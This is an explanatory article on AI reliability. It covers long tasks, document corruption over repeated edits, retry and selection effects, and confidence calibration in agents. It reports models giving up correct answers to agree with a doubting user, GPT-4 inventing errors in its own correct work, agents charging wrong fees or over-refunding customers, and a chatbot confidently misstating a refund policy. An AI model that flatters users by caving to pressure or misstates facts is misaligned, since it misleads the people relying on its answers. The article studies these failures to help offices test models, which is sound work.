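One would expect this shortfall if some tasks suit a model and others don't, regardless of length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks close to that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A model like this will fail some short tasks on every attempt, which lowers its 80% horizon, but it will also complete some very long ones.

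An office would care more about a 99% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time, but METR doesn't publish one. Measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. If the error rate were constant, a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50% success would have a horizon of about ten minutes at 99%. The true figure is probably even shorter, because the 80% horizon is already well below what a constant error rate would predict.

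METR's "long" tasks also differ from the clerk's. A typical one is debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. By that definition, a payroll for 1,000 people is a short task, because many workers could split the payslips. Mistakes still add up across the payroll, but one wrong payslip needn't cause another if the model starts each one with a clean context.

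Researchers who have reanalysed METR's data trust the trend more than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But the individual horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the estimates of how long tasks take people were off by as much as people's times differ from one another.

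Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases, so the time a task takes people isn't a count of equally risky steps.

The tasks are also tidier than real work, since they come with full instructions and a program can check the result. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's measurements with data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. The forecast length of tasks that models can complete with 80% success was 33 times as long as in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as in Google's. These ratios are only a rough guide, because they are one commentator's calculation and the forecasts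 extend METR's results using scores on other benchmarks.

METR has since made its test harder by adding much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Models are still improving exponentially at some kinds of work, but they do worse where success depends on judgement. For instance, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

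### Editing a document and undoing the edit

Mistakes can also accumulate in a file that a model edits repeatedly, since each edit starts from the result of the last one. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (April 2026), Microsoft researchers Laban, Schnabel and Neville measured this damage with a test called DELEGATE-52.

The researchers paired every edit with its inverse so that they could grade the model without writing out the correct result of each edit. In one example, the model splits a non-profit's accounting ledger into a separate file for each category of expense. Then, in a new session with no memory of the first, it merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so anything missing or changed is an error the model made.

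The test covers 52 kinds of document, including recipes, subtitles, crystal structures, sheet music and program code. The researchers used real documents of roughly 2,000 to 5,000 tokens and added related files that the model didn't need. For each kind of document, they wrote a program to compare the result with the original. The recipe program takes off points if 200 grams of butter becomes 800, but accepts 0.2 kilograms as the same amount. Each model did ten round trips in a row (20 interactions), and nobody corrected its work in between.

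All 19 models damaged the documents. The three best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, lost an average of 25% of the content by the end, and the average loss across all the models was about 50%. The main exception was Python code, which 17 of the 19 models preserved almost perfectly. Laban and colleagues called a model ready for a type of document if it scored at least 98% after 20 interactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, met that standard for 11 of the 52 types.

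About 80% of the loss came from large failures rather than a gradual buildup of small errors. Models returned the document nearly intact on many round trips and then lost 10 to 30 points or more on a single one. Stronger models had these failures later and less often.

The stronger models' errors were also harder to notice. Weak models mostly left items out, while the best ones mostly kept the right number of items but changed their contents. A clerk might notice that a ledger has lost 30 rows, but is much less likely to notice a wrong amount in one row. A second model may miss these errors too. When the researchers asked GPT-5.4 to judge how well documents matched their originals, its scores agreed only moderately with those of the specialised programs, and it tended to score damaged documents too highly if they looked similar to the originals.

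Splitting, merging and sorting a whole document into categories did more damage than local changes to the text. Longer documents were also damaged more. After 20 interactions, GPT-5.4 kept 91.4% of documents of about 1,000 tokens, but only 59.9% of documents of about 10,000. Removing unneeded files raised its main score from 71.5% to 77.8%, so giving the model only the files it needs can reduce the damage a little.

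### Does the damage follow the formula?

If each round trip preserved the same share of what was left, the score after ten round trips would be the score after one raised to the tenth power. The table compares that prediction with the measured results for six of the models.

| Model | Kept after one round trip | Predicted after ten | Measured after ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72% | 80.9% |
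| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 55% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 56% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 39% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 41% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 0.04% | 14.7% |

The formula underestimates the scores of all six models. For Gemini 3.1 Pro it is close at first, predicting 82% after six round trips, when the measured score was 83.9%. After that the losses slowed, and the score didn't fall at all between the ninth and tenth round trips.

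One reason is that a similarity score measures how much of the document is still right, while $p^t$ in the formula is the probability that nothing has gone wrong, so a single mistake counts as failure of the whole task. If a model garbles the same paragraph of a contract twice, only that one paragraph is lost. A badly damaged document also has less correct text left to damage, and it will usually keep some resemblance to the original.

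Averaging over different documents slows the decline further. If three quarters of the documents came through every round trip unchanged and the other quarter kept 87.2% of their content each time, the average after one round trip would be 96.8%, the same as Gemini's. After ten, the documents in the second group would keep only about 25% of their content, but the overall average would be 81%, very close to the measured 80.9%. These proportions are invented, but real documents do vary in this way, as the results for Python show.

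The study also reports a true probability, the share of runs that had at least one large failure. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 6.5% of runs had one on the first round trip. If the risk stayed constant on each round trip, that share would reach 49% after ten, but the measured figure was 38.1%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the prediction was 77% and the measured figure was 49.7%. The formula overstates the risk here as well, probably because the documents most prone to failure fail early and the remaining ones are less likely to fail. Most documents also had fewer than ten possible edits, so later round trips repeated earlier ones, and an edit that went well once is likely to go well again.

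The damage slows down, but it doesn't seem to stop. When Laban and colleagues ran some models for 100 interactions, GPT-5.4's score fell to 58.7%, compared with the roughly 5% the formula would have predicted, and it had not levelled off.

A short trial is a poor guide to a long job, so an office that wants to know how a model will handle 20 edits to a file has to test it on 20 edits. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one round trip, but Kimi K2.5 finished almost 16 points ahead.

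### A basic set of tools, and Microsoft's clarification

In the main experiment, models had to write out the whole document for each edit, so they could damage parts that the edit shouldn't touch. A program that changes only the relevant lines should be safer, so Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models a simple harness for reading and writing files and running code.

All four models did slightly worse with the tools. GPT-5.4's final score fell from 71.5% to 68.3%, and the average drop was about six points. The models typically made eight to 12 tool calls per edit and had to read two to five times as much text. GPT-5.4 ran code for 45% of its edits and wrote the files out itself for most of the others, while the older GPT-4.1 ran code for only 10%. The researchers had left out tasks that a short program could do by itself, such as sorting a spreadsheet, so the experiment provides little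 evidence about exact calculations, where a program can do the whole job.

The study attracted enough attention that the researchers published a clarification, Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test of work that people hand over with little checking between steps. The scores measure how well the content survives, not whether the model completed the task or satisfied the user. The clarification reports losses of 19% to 34% for strong models, but less than 1% on average for Python. It also warns against treating the simple harness as typical of commercial systems, which can add checks, specialised tools and human review.

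These are fair limits on what the study shows. In ordinary work, few people ask a model to restructure a document ten times and undo the change each time, and changing one clause of a contract is a much smaller edit than splitting a ledger into a dozen files. But the test is lenient in one respect. Models carried out only part of the instruction in about one step in six, and a half-finished edit is easier to undo. Microsoft, which sells AI systems for office work, also gives no scores for the better-protected systems it describes, so its clarification doesn't show how much of the damage they prevent.

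The results are also dated, because the newest models in the study came out in early 2026 and are several releases behind the current ones. GPT-4o kept 14.7% of the content, while GPT-5.4, in a version from 16 months later, kept 71.5%. Today's best models have probably improved again, so 25% is probably too high an estimate of the content they would lose.

The checks Microsoft mentions can be simple. After a model splits the ledger, a program can add up the amounts in the new files and stop the job if the total differs from the original. This would catch a missing row, and nearly always a changed amount, before the next edit builds on the error. It wouldn't catch an expense the model put in the wrong category, because the total would be the same.

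## How repeated prompting can hide an unreliable result

People who spot a mistake in a model's work usually ask it to try again. Suppose the clerk wants a table of every overdue invoice in a folder of correspondence, and the model has a 30% chance of getting the whole table right on each attempt. The first table leaves out a customer, so she asks for another. Over five attempts, the chance of at least one correct table is 83% ($1-0.7^5$). If she gets one, she will probably keep it, forget the others and tell a colleague that the model can do the job.

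The model can produce a correct table in the sense of pass@5, which counts a success if at least one of five attempts is correct. But its pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct, is still 30%. The clerk got a correct table by reading every one and rejecting the bad ones. If her colleague runs the same prompt once and forwards the result unread, it will be wrong seven times in ten.

The outcome also depends on how well she checks. Suppose she always accepts a correct table, but overlooks the mistake in a wrong one with probability $f$. If she keeps asking until she is satisfied, the chance that the table she accepts is correct is

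$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f},$$

where $p$ is pass@1. If she overlooks 10% of wrong tables, 81% of the tables she accepts will be correct. On a harder job with a pass@1 of 5%, the same care gives only 34%, so about two in three accepted tables are wrong. More attempts don't improve these figures, because each one is also another chance for a wrong table to get past her.

### Selection, information and fitting

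Choosing among attempts, as the clerk did, is selection, and it leaves the model just as likely to fail next time. But people usually write back as well as retrying, and what they write can improve the answer in other ways.

If the clerk writes "you left out Harlow & Sons", she adds information. The next table may well include that customer, but the clerk, not the model, found the omission. Her correction also helps only with this table, whereas she can put a general rule such as "subtract any credit notes" in the prompt and reuse it next month.

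She may also fit the prompt too closely to her test examples, which researchers call overfitting. After a few failures she adds "take the amount from the box at the bottom right", and the model gets all ten of her test invoices right. The instruction works because those ten customers use the same layout, and it will fail on an invoice that has the delivery charge in that box.

A prompt can look better than it is even if none of the changes to it improved it. Suppose the clerk tries 20 wordings on the same ten invoices, and each wording has a true accuracy of 80%. Each has an 11% chance of getting all ten right ($0.8^{10}$). If their results are independent, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 90%. She would naturally pick that wording, but it would still fail on one new invoice in five.

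### One hundred graph colourings

In 2023, many researchers believed that models could improve their answers by criticising them and trying again. Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, tested this with an experiment that separated the effect of selecting among several answers from the effect of the information in the criticism.

The researchers used graph colouring. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines. The task is to colour the points, using no more than a given number of colours, so that no two joined points match. Scheduling exams is the same problem, with exams as points, time slots as colours, and a line between any two exams that share a student. Finding a colouring can be hard, but a short program can check one by looking at each line, so the researchers had a sound verifier.

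They generated 100 random graphs with 10 to 17 points and an average of 24 lines, and asked GPT-4 to colour them in several ways:

| Method | Graphs coloured correctly, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 16 |
| Up to 15 rounds of criticism by GPT-4 itself | 1 |
| Up to 15 rounds of feedback from the checking program | about 40 |
| 15 separate attempts, with the program picking out any correct one | 40 |

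Self-criticism did worse than no criticism because GPT-4 rejected its own correct answers. It produced a correct colouring at some point for 40 of the graphs, but rejected 39 of them after inventing errors, often by claiming that two points of the same colour were joined when they weren't. The one success came after the last round of criticism, when GPT-4 could no longer reject it. In a separate test, GPT-4 checked 500 colourings, of which 118 were correct. It accepted 30, of which only five were correct.

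The checking program raised the score to about 40, but the content of its feedback hardly mattered. One version of the feedback included only a notice that the colouring was wrong and an instruction to try again, another identified the first error, and a third listed every error. The differences between the three were insignificant, and 15 separate attempts with no feedback did as well. Stechly and colleagues concluded that the gain came from giving the model more chances and using a sound verifier to pick out a correct answer.

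When the program named an error, GPT-4's next colouring fixed it 94% of the time. But changing one point's colour can create a clash with another of its neighbours, which may be why these repairs didn't raise the score. The researchers also sent complaints about pairs of points that had no error, and by their count GPT-4 acted on these 94% of the time too.

The 40% is also lower than it would be if every graph were equally hard. With an independent 16% chance on each attempt, GPT-4 would solve about 93% of the graphs within 15 attempts ($1-0.84^{15}$). It must have had almost no chance of solving some of them. The results would fit a model that solves 40 of the 100 graphs 40% of the time and never solves the other 60. That model would average 16% on single attempts, solve practically all of the 40 within 15 attempts, and gain nothing from further retries. The real split was surely less clean.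 The comparison is also rough, because the single attempts used a temperature of 0 and the 15 separate ones used a temperature of 1.

With only 100 graphs, each score near 40 has a margin of error of about ten points, so detailed feedback may have helped a little without the experiment showing it. The experiment also used GPT-4, which is long out of date. Comparing the conversation with separate attempts is still the right test. Anyone who thinks a model is improving through conversation can give it the same number of fresh attempts without feedback and see whether the conversation does better.

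### Asking "Are you sure?"

Users often give a model much less information than the checking program did. "Are you sure?" hints that the user has doubts but says nothing about the task. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) tested five challenges of this kind on ten models that had just answered classification questions. The models changed 46% of their answers, and their accuracy fell by an average of 17%. "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered accuracy about three times as much as "Are you absolutely certain about that?"

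Every model changed its wrong answers more often than its right ones, so the challenges did prompt some useful reconsideration. Accuracy fell anyway because the models had more right answers to lose. If a model starts with accuracy $a$, abandons right answers with probability $l$ and corrects wrong ones with probability $g$, its accuracy changes by

$$(1-a)\,g-a\,l.$$

GPT-4's first answers were right 88% of the time. When challenged, it changed about 10% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, so it lost about nine percentage points of accuracy and could regain at most three or four. The net loss grows as a model's initial accuracy rises, if it changes right and wrong answers at the same rates. Challenging a model that is right 95% of the time lowers its accuracy on average unless it is at least 19 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a right one.

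The wording seems to matter because models learn to treat doubt as a sign of error. In *Understanding the Effects of Iterative Prompting on Truthfulness*, Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) found that asking "Are you sure?" once cut GPT-3.5's accuracy on a set of trick questions from about 70% to 45%. The model began every reply to the challenge with an apology. When the researchers repeated the original question instead, apologies became less common and accuracy rose from 69% to 74% over ten rounds.

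More recent models vary widely. *Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026) tested four models on 200 mathematics and reasoning questions, then challenged every answer in two ways. The table shows how many answers were right each time.

| Model | First answer | After "Are you sure?" | After "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 166 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 49 |
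| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 77 |

Gemini 3 Pro improved slightly when asked "Are you sure?", correcting seven wrong answers and abandoning two right ones. GPT-5.2 abandoned 72 right answers after the same question but did better when flatly contradicted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better with the question than with the contradiction.

A model can keep its correct answers when challenged in one test but abandon them in another. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) put nine reasoning models through eight rounds of pushback on multiple-choice questions they had answered correctly. Eight of the nine were more consistent than GPT-4o. GPT-5.2 changed its answer at some point on only 13% of the questions, although it had abandoned more than half of its correct answers after one challenge in Saadat and Nemzer's test. The two tests used different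 questions and may have used different reasoning settings. Claude 4.5 did badly in both. It had the highest initial accuracy of the nine but changed its answer at least once on 52% of the questions it had answered correctly.

Models are more likely to give up an answer when a challenge includes reasons than when it only expresses doubt. *Who Flips?* (2026) had models write an argument for a wrong option, then used that argument in a new session to challenge a model that had answered correctly. The seven models abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of their right answers.

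The models in these tests are older than the current ones, which may well do better. The tests also differ from ordinary use because researchers challenge every answer, while the clerk asks "Are you sure?" only when a figure looks wrong to her. If her suspicions are usually correct, most of the changes she sees will be improvements, and the model will seem good at catching its mistakes even though her doubt prompted each correction.

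Her suspicions can also be wrong. Suppose the model correctly gives an amount due of £4,817.50, and she replies that she thought it was £4,871.50. Li and colleagues found that proposing a specific wrong answer was the most or second most effective kind of challenge across the models. If the model changes its answer to match hers, she may take that as independent confirmation.

### Instructions spread over several messages

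A user can also cause a model to make mistakes without challenging it, by explaining the job a little at a time. The clerk might ask for a letter about an overdue invoice, then add that she means the March one, then that the customer has already paid half. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) studied this with 600 instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying databases and solving word problems. They split each instruction into pieces, and another model, playing the user, revealed at most one piece per message.

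Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was on average 39% lower when models got an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they got it all at once. Models kept 95% of their performance when they received all the pieces in a single message, so splitting the instruction didn't cause the loss by itself.

Most of the decline was in reliability. Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times and compared the best runs with the worst. The best runs got only about 16% worse, but the gap between best and worst more than doubled, to about 50 points. One successful conversation is therefore poor evidence that the next will succeed, because it shows roughly what the model can do on a good run.

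The scoring was also generous, because a conversation counted as a success as soon as the model gave one correct answer, even after several wrong ones. This gives the model several attempts and a sound verifier to choose among them. A user without such a verifier might accept an early wrong answer, or prompt the model into changing a correct one.

The researchers found that models tend to answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then rely on those assumptions when the missing details arrive. Repeating the details helps only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59% when it received the instruction in pieces and 77% when the simulated user restated everything in a final message. It scored 91% when it received the same pieces all at once in a new conversation, so the earlier exchanges still lowered the score by about 14 points. The researchers advise users to ask the model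 for a summary of everything they have told it and take that to a new conversation.

Lowering the temperature did little to make results in conversations more consistent. With GPT-4o at temperature zero, the gap between good and bad runs nearly vanished for single messages but stayed at around 30 points in conversations, where small early differences can grow. Translation didn't get worse when the text was split across several messages, because the model can translate each sentence without knowing what comes next.

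The paper won an award at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. In *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*, Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026) acknowledge concerns that the models it tested are dated, but judge that its conclusions still apply. A retest reported in The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* supports those conclusions. It found losses of up to 33% in models from GPT-5 onward, though some lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

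Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, found a smaller loss when models could search a collection of documents for the answer. Across ten models, scores fell by an average of 11.7% when questions came in pieces. Again the best runs hardly changed, while the gap between good and bad runs grew by 47%. A large drop isn't inevitable, since Gemma-4-31B lost less than a point on average, though its results varied nearly twice as much from run to run.

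Researchers disagree about how well the simulations represent real conversations. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) objects that the simulated user is passive and never corrects the model's wrong assumptions. Real users often would, so their conversations might go better. But each correction also gives the model information, so a better outcome wouldn't show that the model can do the job alone. Laban and colleagues suspect that real conversations go worse than their simulations because real users may change their minds or never supply all the details.

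Training can reduce the problem. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes training models to wait for missing details and then answer as if they had received everything at once. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, improved from 45% to 72% on instructions that came in pieces.

Over a long conversation, a model can also break things it got right earlier. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), six older models revised programs over eight rounds of requests. Depending on the model, between 40% and 73% of the programs lost some correct behaviour, and later rounds rarely restored it. A user who checks only the latest change won't notice the loss. After asking for a friendlier tone four times, the clerk will probably check the tone of the fifth letter and may not check the amount again.

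### When models do correct themselves

Models have become better at finding their own mistakes since GPT-4 rejected its correct colourings. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers inserted errors into models' reasoning and let the models continue. Every model sometimes recovered, including those without special training in reasoning. One wrote "the problem states that the discount is 30%, not 50%" and redid the calculation. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was the only one whose accuracy didn't fall noticeably.

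Models often fail to correct errors that they are able to correct. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that most models missed errors in their own answers but could catch the same kind of error when the user presented it. Adding a word such as "But" or "However" after the mistake could be enough to start a correction. The researchers think training data is a likely cause, because typical example answers contain almost no self-corrections for a model to imitate.

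That is a real gain from prompting, because the added word gives the model no information about the right answer. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) tested self-correction methods on common sense, mathematics and code, and found that they could also produce real gains in accuracy, especially on complex reasoning. Combining methods helped further. Reasoning models, which already check their work before answering, gained little and took much longer.

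Outside feedback can help even a strong model if it includes information the model couldn't have known. For example, an error message can show that a program crashed on line 40 when it ran, or a clerk can supply a missing credit note that the model couldn't have reconstructed by reasoning further. A tester still needs to compare the results with those from the same number of fresh attempts to find out whether such feedback helps more than retrying.

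### When retrying is legitimate

An unreliable model is acceptable in a system that reliably catches its failures. If a sound verifier checks every attempt, the system can accept only correct answers even when the model's pass@1 is 30%. The verifier can be a few lines of code, or a solver or proof checker for harder problems. It has to be sound for the property that matters. For example, a program that compares a ledger's totals doesn't check whether the entries are in the right categories.

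An office also has to count the attempts, so that it knows how often retrying fails and what the retries cost. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, a correct answer takes 20 attempts on average, and some cases may never get one. In the graph-colouring test, about 60 of the 100 graphs used up every attempt without success. The office therefore needs a limit on retries and a person to take over the cases that reach it.

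The check must also stay in place once the system is in use. An office might test a model on last year's invoices by having it read each one five times and keeping whichever amount agrees with the ledger. The trial would measure pass@5, and the results would look excellent. But new invoices aren't in the ledger yet, so the office would have no way to choose among the five readings, and accuracy would fall to that of a single attempt, or pass@1.

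### Testing with a frozen prompt

To find out how a model will perform without such help, the office should first freeze everything that affects the output, including the prompt, model version, settings and tools. It should then test the model on cases that nobody looked at while writing the prompt, preferably a random sample of real work with awkward invoices left in. It should also write down what counts as correct before seeing any results, since people are tempted to excuse near misses afterwards.

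The model then gets each case without any hints, follow-ups such as "Are you sure?" or second chances that it won't have in normal use. Running each case several times shows which failures happen every time and which happen only sometimes. If the finished system will include automatic checks and retries, the test should include them too, and the office should score the final output.

The office should also count every repair a person makes, however small. Suppose the model produces 100 tables, of which 70 are correct, 25 become correct after one hint, and 5 have to be redone by the clerk. She may well remember this as 95 successes, but the success rate for unattended work is 70%.

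Even a perfect score leaves some doubt, and a small test leaves a lot. If the true failure rate is $r$, the chance of $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible:

$$r = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If a model completes 300 trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1%. If the rate were 1% or more, 300 trials in a row without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of trials. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

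| Trials, all correct | Failure rate could still be as high as | Wrong payslips in 1,000 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 260 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

A model that fails a quarter of the time can still produce ten good results in a row, which would convince most people that it is reliable. If one trial fails, the office would need a longer test, about 470 trials in total, to support the same 1% limit.

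The trials also have to be independent, and repeated runs of the same invoice aren't. Running 60 invoices five times each gives 300 results, but if the model's failures recur on every run of an invoice, those results provide little more information than 60 trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is closer to 5% than 1%. Estimating how often the model will get an invoice it can't handle requires more invoices, because repeated runs only measure its consistency. If 300 different invoices all come from the same three customers, the result may not apply to a fourth.

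Trying new prompts until one passes can also spoil this test. A prompt with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without an error. If the office tries up to 20 such prompts, the chance that at least one does so is about 63%, assuming the results are independent. So if the model fails and somebody rewrites the prompt, the old invoices can be used to improve it, but the next test needs a new batch.

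## Whether models can tell when they are likely to be wrong

An office could still use a model that makes too many errors if its staff knew which answers to doubt. Suppose a model misreads 100 of 1,000 invoices. If it flagged exactly those 100, a clerk would need to check only them. If it flagged none, she would have to check all 1,000, even though the error rate is the same.

Humanity's First Exam suggests that a model's weak spots are hard to learn from experience. The clerk could instead ask the model how confident it is in each answer.

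### Calibration and discrimination

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and a model can be well calibrated but discriminate poorly, or the reverse.

Suppose a model reads 1,000 invoices, gets 900 right, and assigns each one a 90% confidence score. The scores are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help a clerk find the errors because they are all the same. If she checks 100 invoices, she will find about ten errors and miss about 90.

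Model B reports 99% confidence on 900 invoices, of which 891 are right, and 9% confidence on the other 100, of which nine are right. It is also perfectly calibrated. If the clerk checks the 100 low-confidence invoices, she will find 91 errors and miss the nine among the other 900. After her corrections, 99.1% of the invoices are right, compared with 91% for Model A with the same amount of checking.

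A common measure of discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Model A scores 0.5, which is no better than chance, and Model B scores 0.95.

How well the clerk can choose which invoices to check depends on the model's discrimination. If Model B's confidence scores were 60% and 50% instead of 99% and 9%, it would be badly calibrated, but the clerk would still check the same 100 invoices. Calibration matters when the office sets a fixed rule, such as paying any invoice without review if the model's confidence is at least 99%.

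The Brier score combines the two. It is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Subtracting it from 1 makes higher scores better, which gives Model A 0.91 and Model B 0.98. Model A scores well even though its confidence is useless for finding errors.

### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton measured calibration and discrimination in their study of agents, first released in February 2026 and later revised for ICML, a major machine-learning conference. The revised version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 (Claude 3 Haiku) and May 2026 (Gemini 3.5 Flash).

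The researchers used two existing tests, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, the customer-service test, because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

Each agent did every task five times, with the temperature at zero where the model allowed it. The researchers then changed the conditions:

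- GPT-4o rewrote each request five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations.
- Each call to a tool had a 20% chance of meeting a simulated fault, such as a timeout or a server error, though a retry could succeed.
- Data came back in a different format, for example with "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00".

After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They also had GPT-4o read the records of the runs and look for rule violations.

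The study has twelve measures, which fall under four dimensions:

| Dimension | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs had the same outcome, used the same kinds of action, took them in the same order and cost about the same |
| Robustness | Accuracy with tool faults, with changed formats and with reworded requests, each compared with normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score |
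| Safety | How often agents broke a rule, and how serious the violations were |

An agent's outcome consistency on a task is $(2\hat p-1)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the share of its runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all five of its runs scores 1, as does one that fails all five. Four successes give a score of 0.36, and three give 0.04. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers report safety separately because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something disastrous the other 1% could still get a high average.

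### Better calibrated, but still poor at spotting failures

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of actions may make consistent behaviour easier than on the open web.

Every model had low outcome consistency. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they can do a task in more ways. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. They handled faulty tools and changed formats well, but rewording lowered many models' accuracy.

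Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination improved somewhat on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. So on GAIA, models became better at estimating how many tasks they would get right, but no better at identifying which ones they would get wrong.

The study's detailed results for τ-bench are worse than its summary suggests. All the models were still severely overconfident, and newer Claude models were only modestly better. For most models, discarding the answers with the lowest confidence raised accuracy no more than discarding answers at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did somewhat better. Confidence was more useful on GAIA, where discarding low-confidence answers raised most models' accuracy at least modestly.

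Some apparent overconfidence came from errors in the test. Calibration looked worse when the researchers put the 24 faulty τ-bench tasks back in, because an agent that was confident and right could be marked wrong. An office could be misled in the same way if it compares a model's confidence with records that contain mistakes.

Newer models broke fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was getting an amount of money wrong, such as charging the wrong fee or refunding more than the customer had paid.

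A chatbot's confident mistake can be expensive. Rabanser and colleagues report that Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, with no sign of doubt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and a tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages.

### How far to trust the reliability scores

Twenty-six tasks are too few to measure discrimination precisely, especially for a model that fails only a few. The researchers used one harness for each test and GPT-4o, an old model, to judge safety. They acknowledge that a temperature of zero may make agents look more reliable than they are in normal use. The models in the study are now at least a generation old.

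The scores are also hard to interpret. Rabanser and colleagues designed them so that higher accuracy wouldn't automatically mean higher reliability, so real progress can lower a score. An agent that always fails a task gets 1 for outcome consistency. If its successor succeeds three times in five, the score falls to 0.04, although most people would prefer the successor. Consistency may have improved slowly partly because agents have started to solve tasks they used to fail every time.

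Predictability has the opposite problem, because the Brier score represents it in the overall score. A model that is right 99% of the time and always reports 99% confidence would score 0.99, even though it couldn't tell which of its answers were wrong.

A more basic objection is that models will become reliable once they are capable enough, since a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent and can report full confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect model, but call the argument "practically vacuous" because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. They argue that when a model is imperfect, it matters whether it fails the same tasks every time, because then an engineer can find the cause or avoid giving it those tasks.

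They also expect models to stay well short of 100%, because researchers keep writing harder tests. This argument is less convincing for office work, since invoices don't get harder as models improve. If a model read an office's own invoices with 99% accuracy, the clerk would still want to use its confidence to decide which ones to check, but she would have little use for it if accuracy ever reached 99.99%.

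### Repeated runs with newer agents

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger and more recent test of consistency. Between 7 November and 2 December 2026, 19 models made 84,600 attempts at 100 everyday tasks. Each model tried each task three times at each of three levels of reasoning effort, in each of five harnesses (four for one model).

The tasks are based on patterns in more than ten million requests to personal assistants. Most start with a folder of well over a hundred files, some of them out of date or contradictory. Each task typically has seven or eight requirements, covering both correctness and safety, and an attempt passes only if it meets all of them.

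Agents passed 42.9% of attempts. With three attempts, they passed at least one 59.9% of the time and all three 26.5% of the time. The table shows results for some of the models, averaged over harnesses and effort levels. The last column is the second figure divided by the first, which is the chance that if one attempt passes, the other two do too.

| Model | Single attempts passed | All three passed | Other two pass if one does |
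|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% | 78% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 47.0% | 76% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 58.8% | 46.7% | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 44.8% | 76% |
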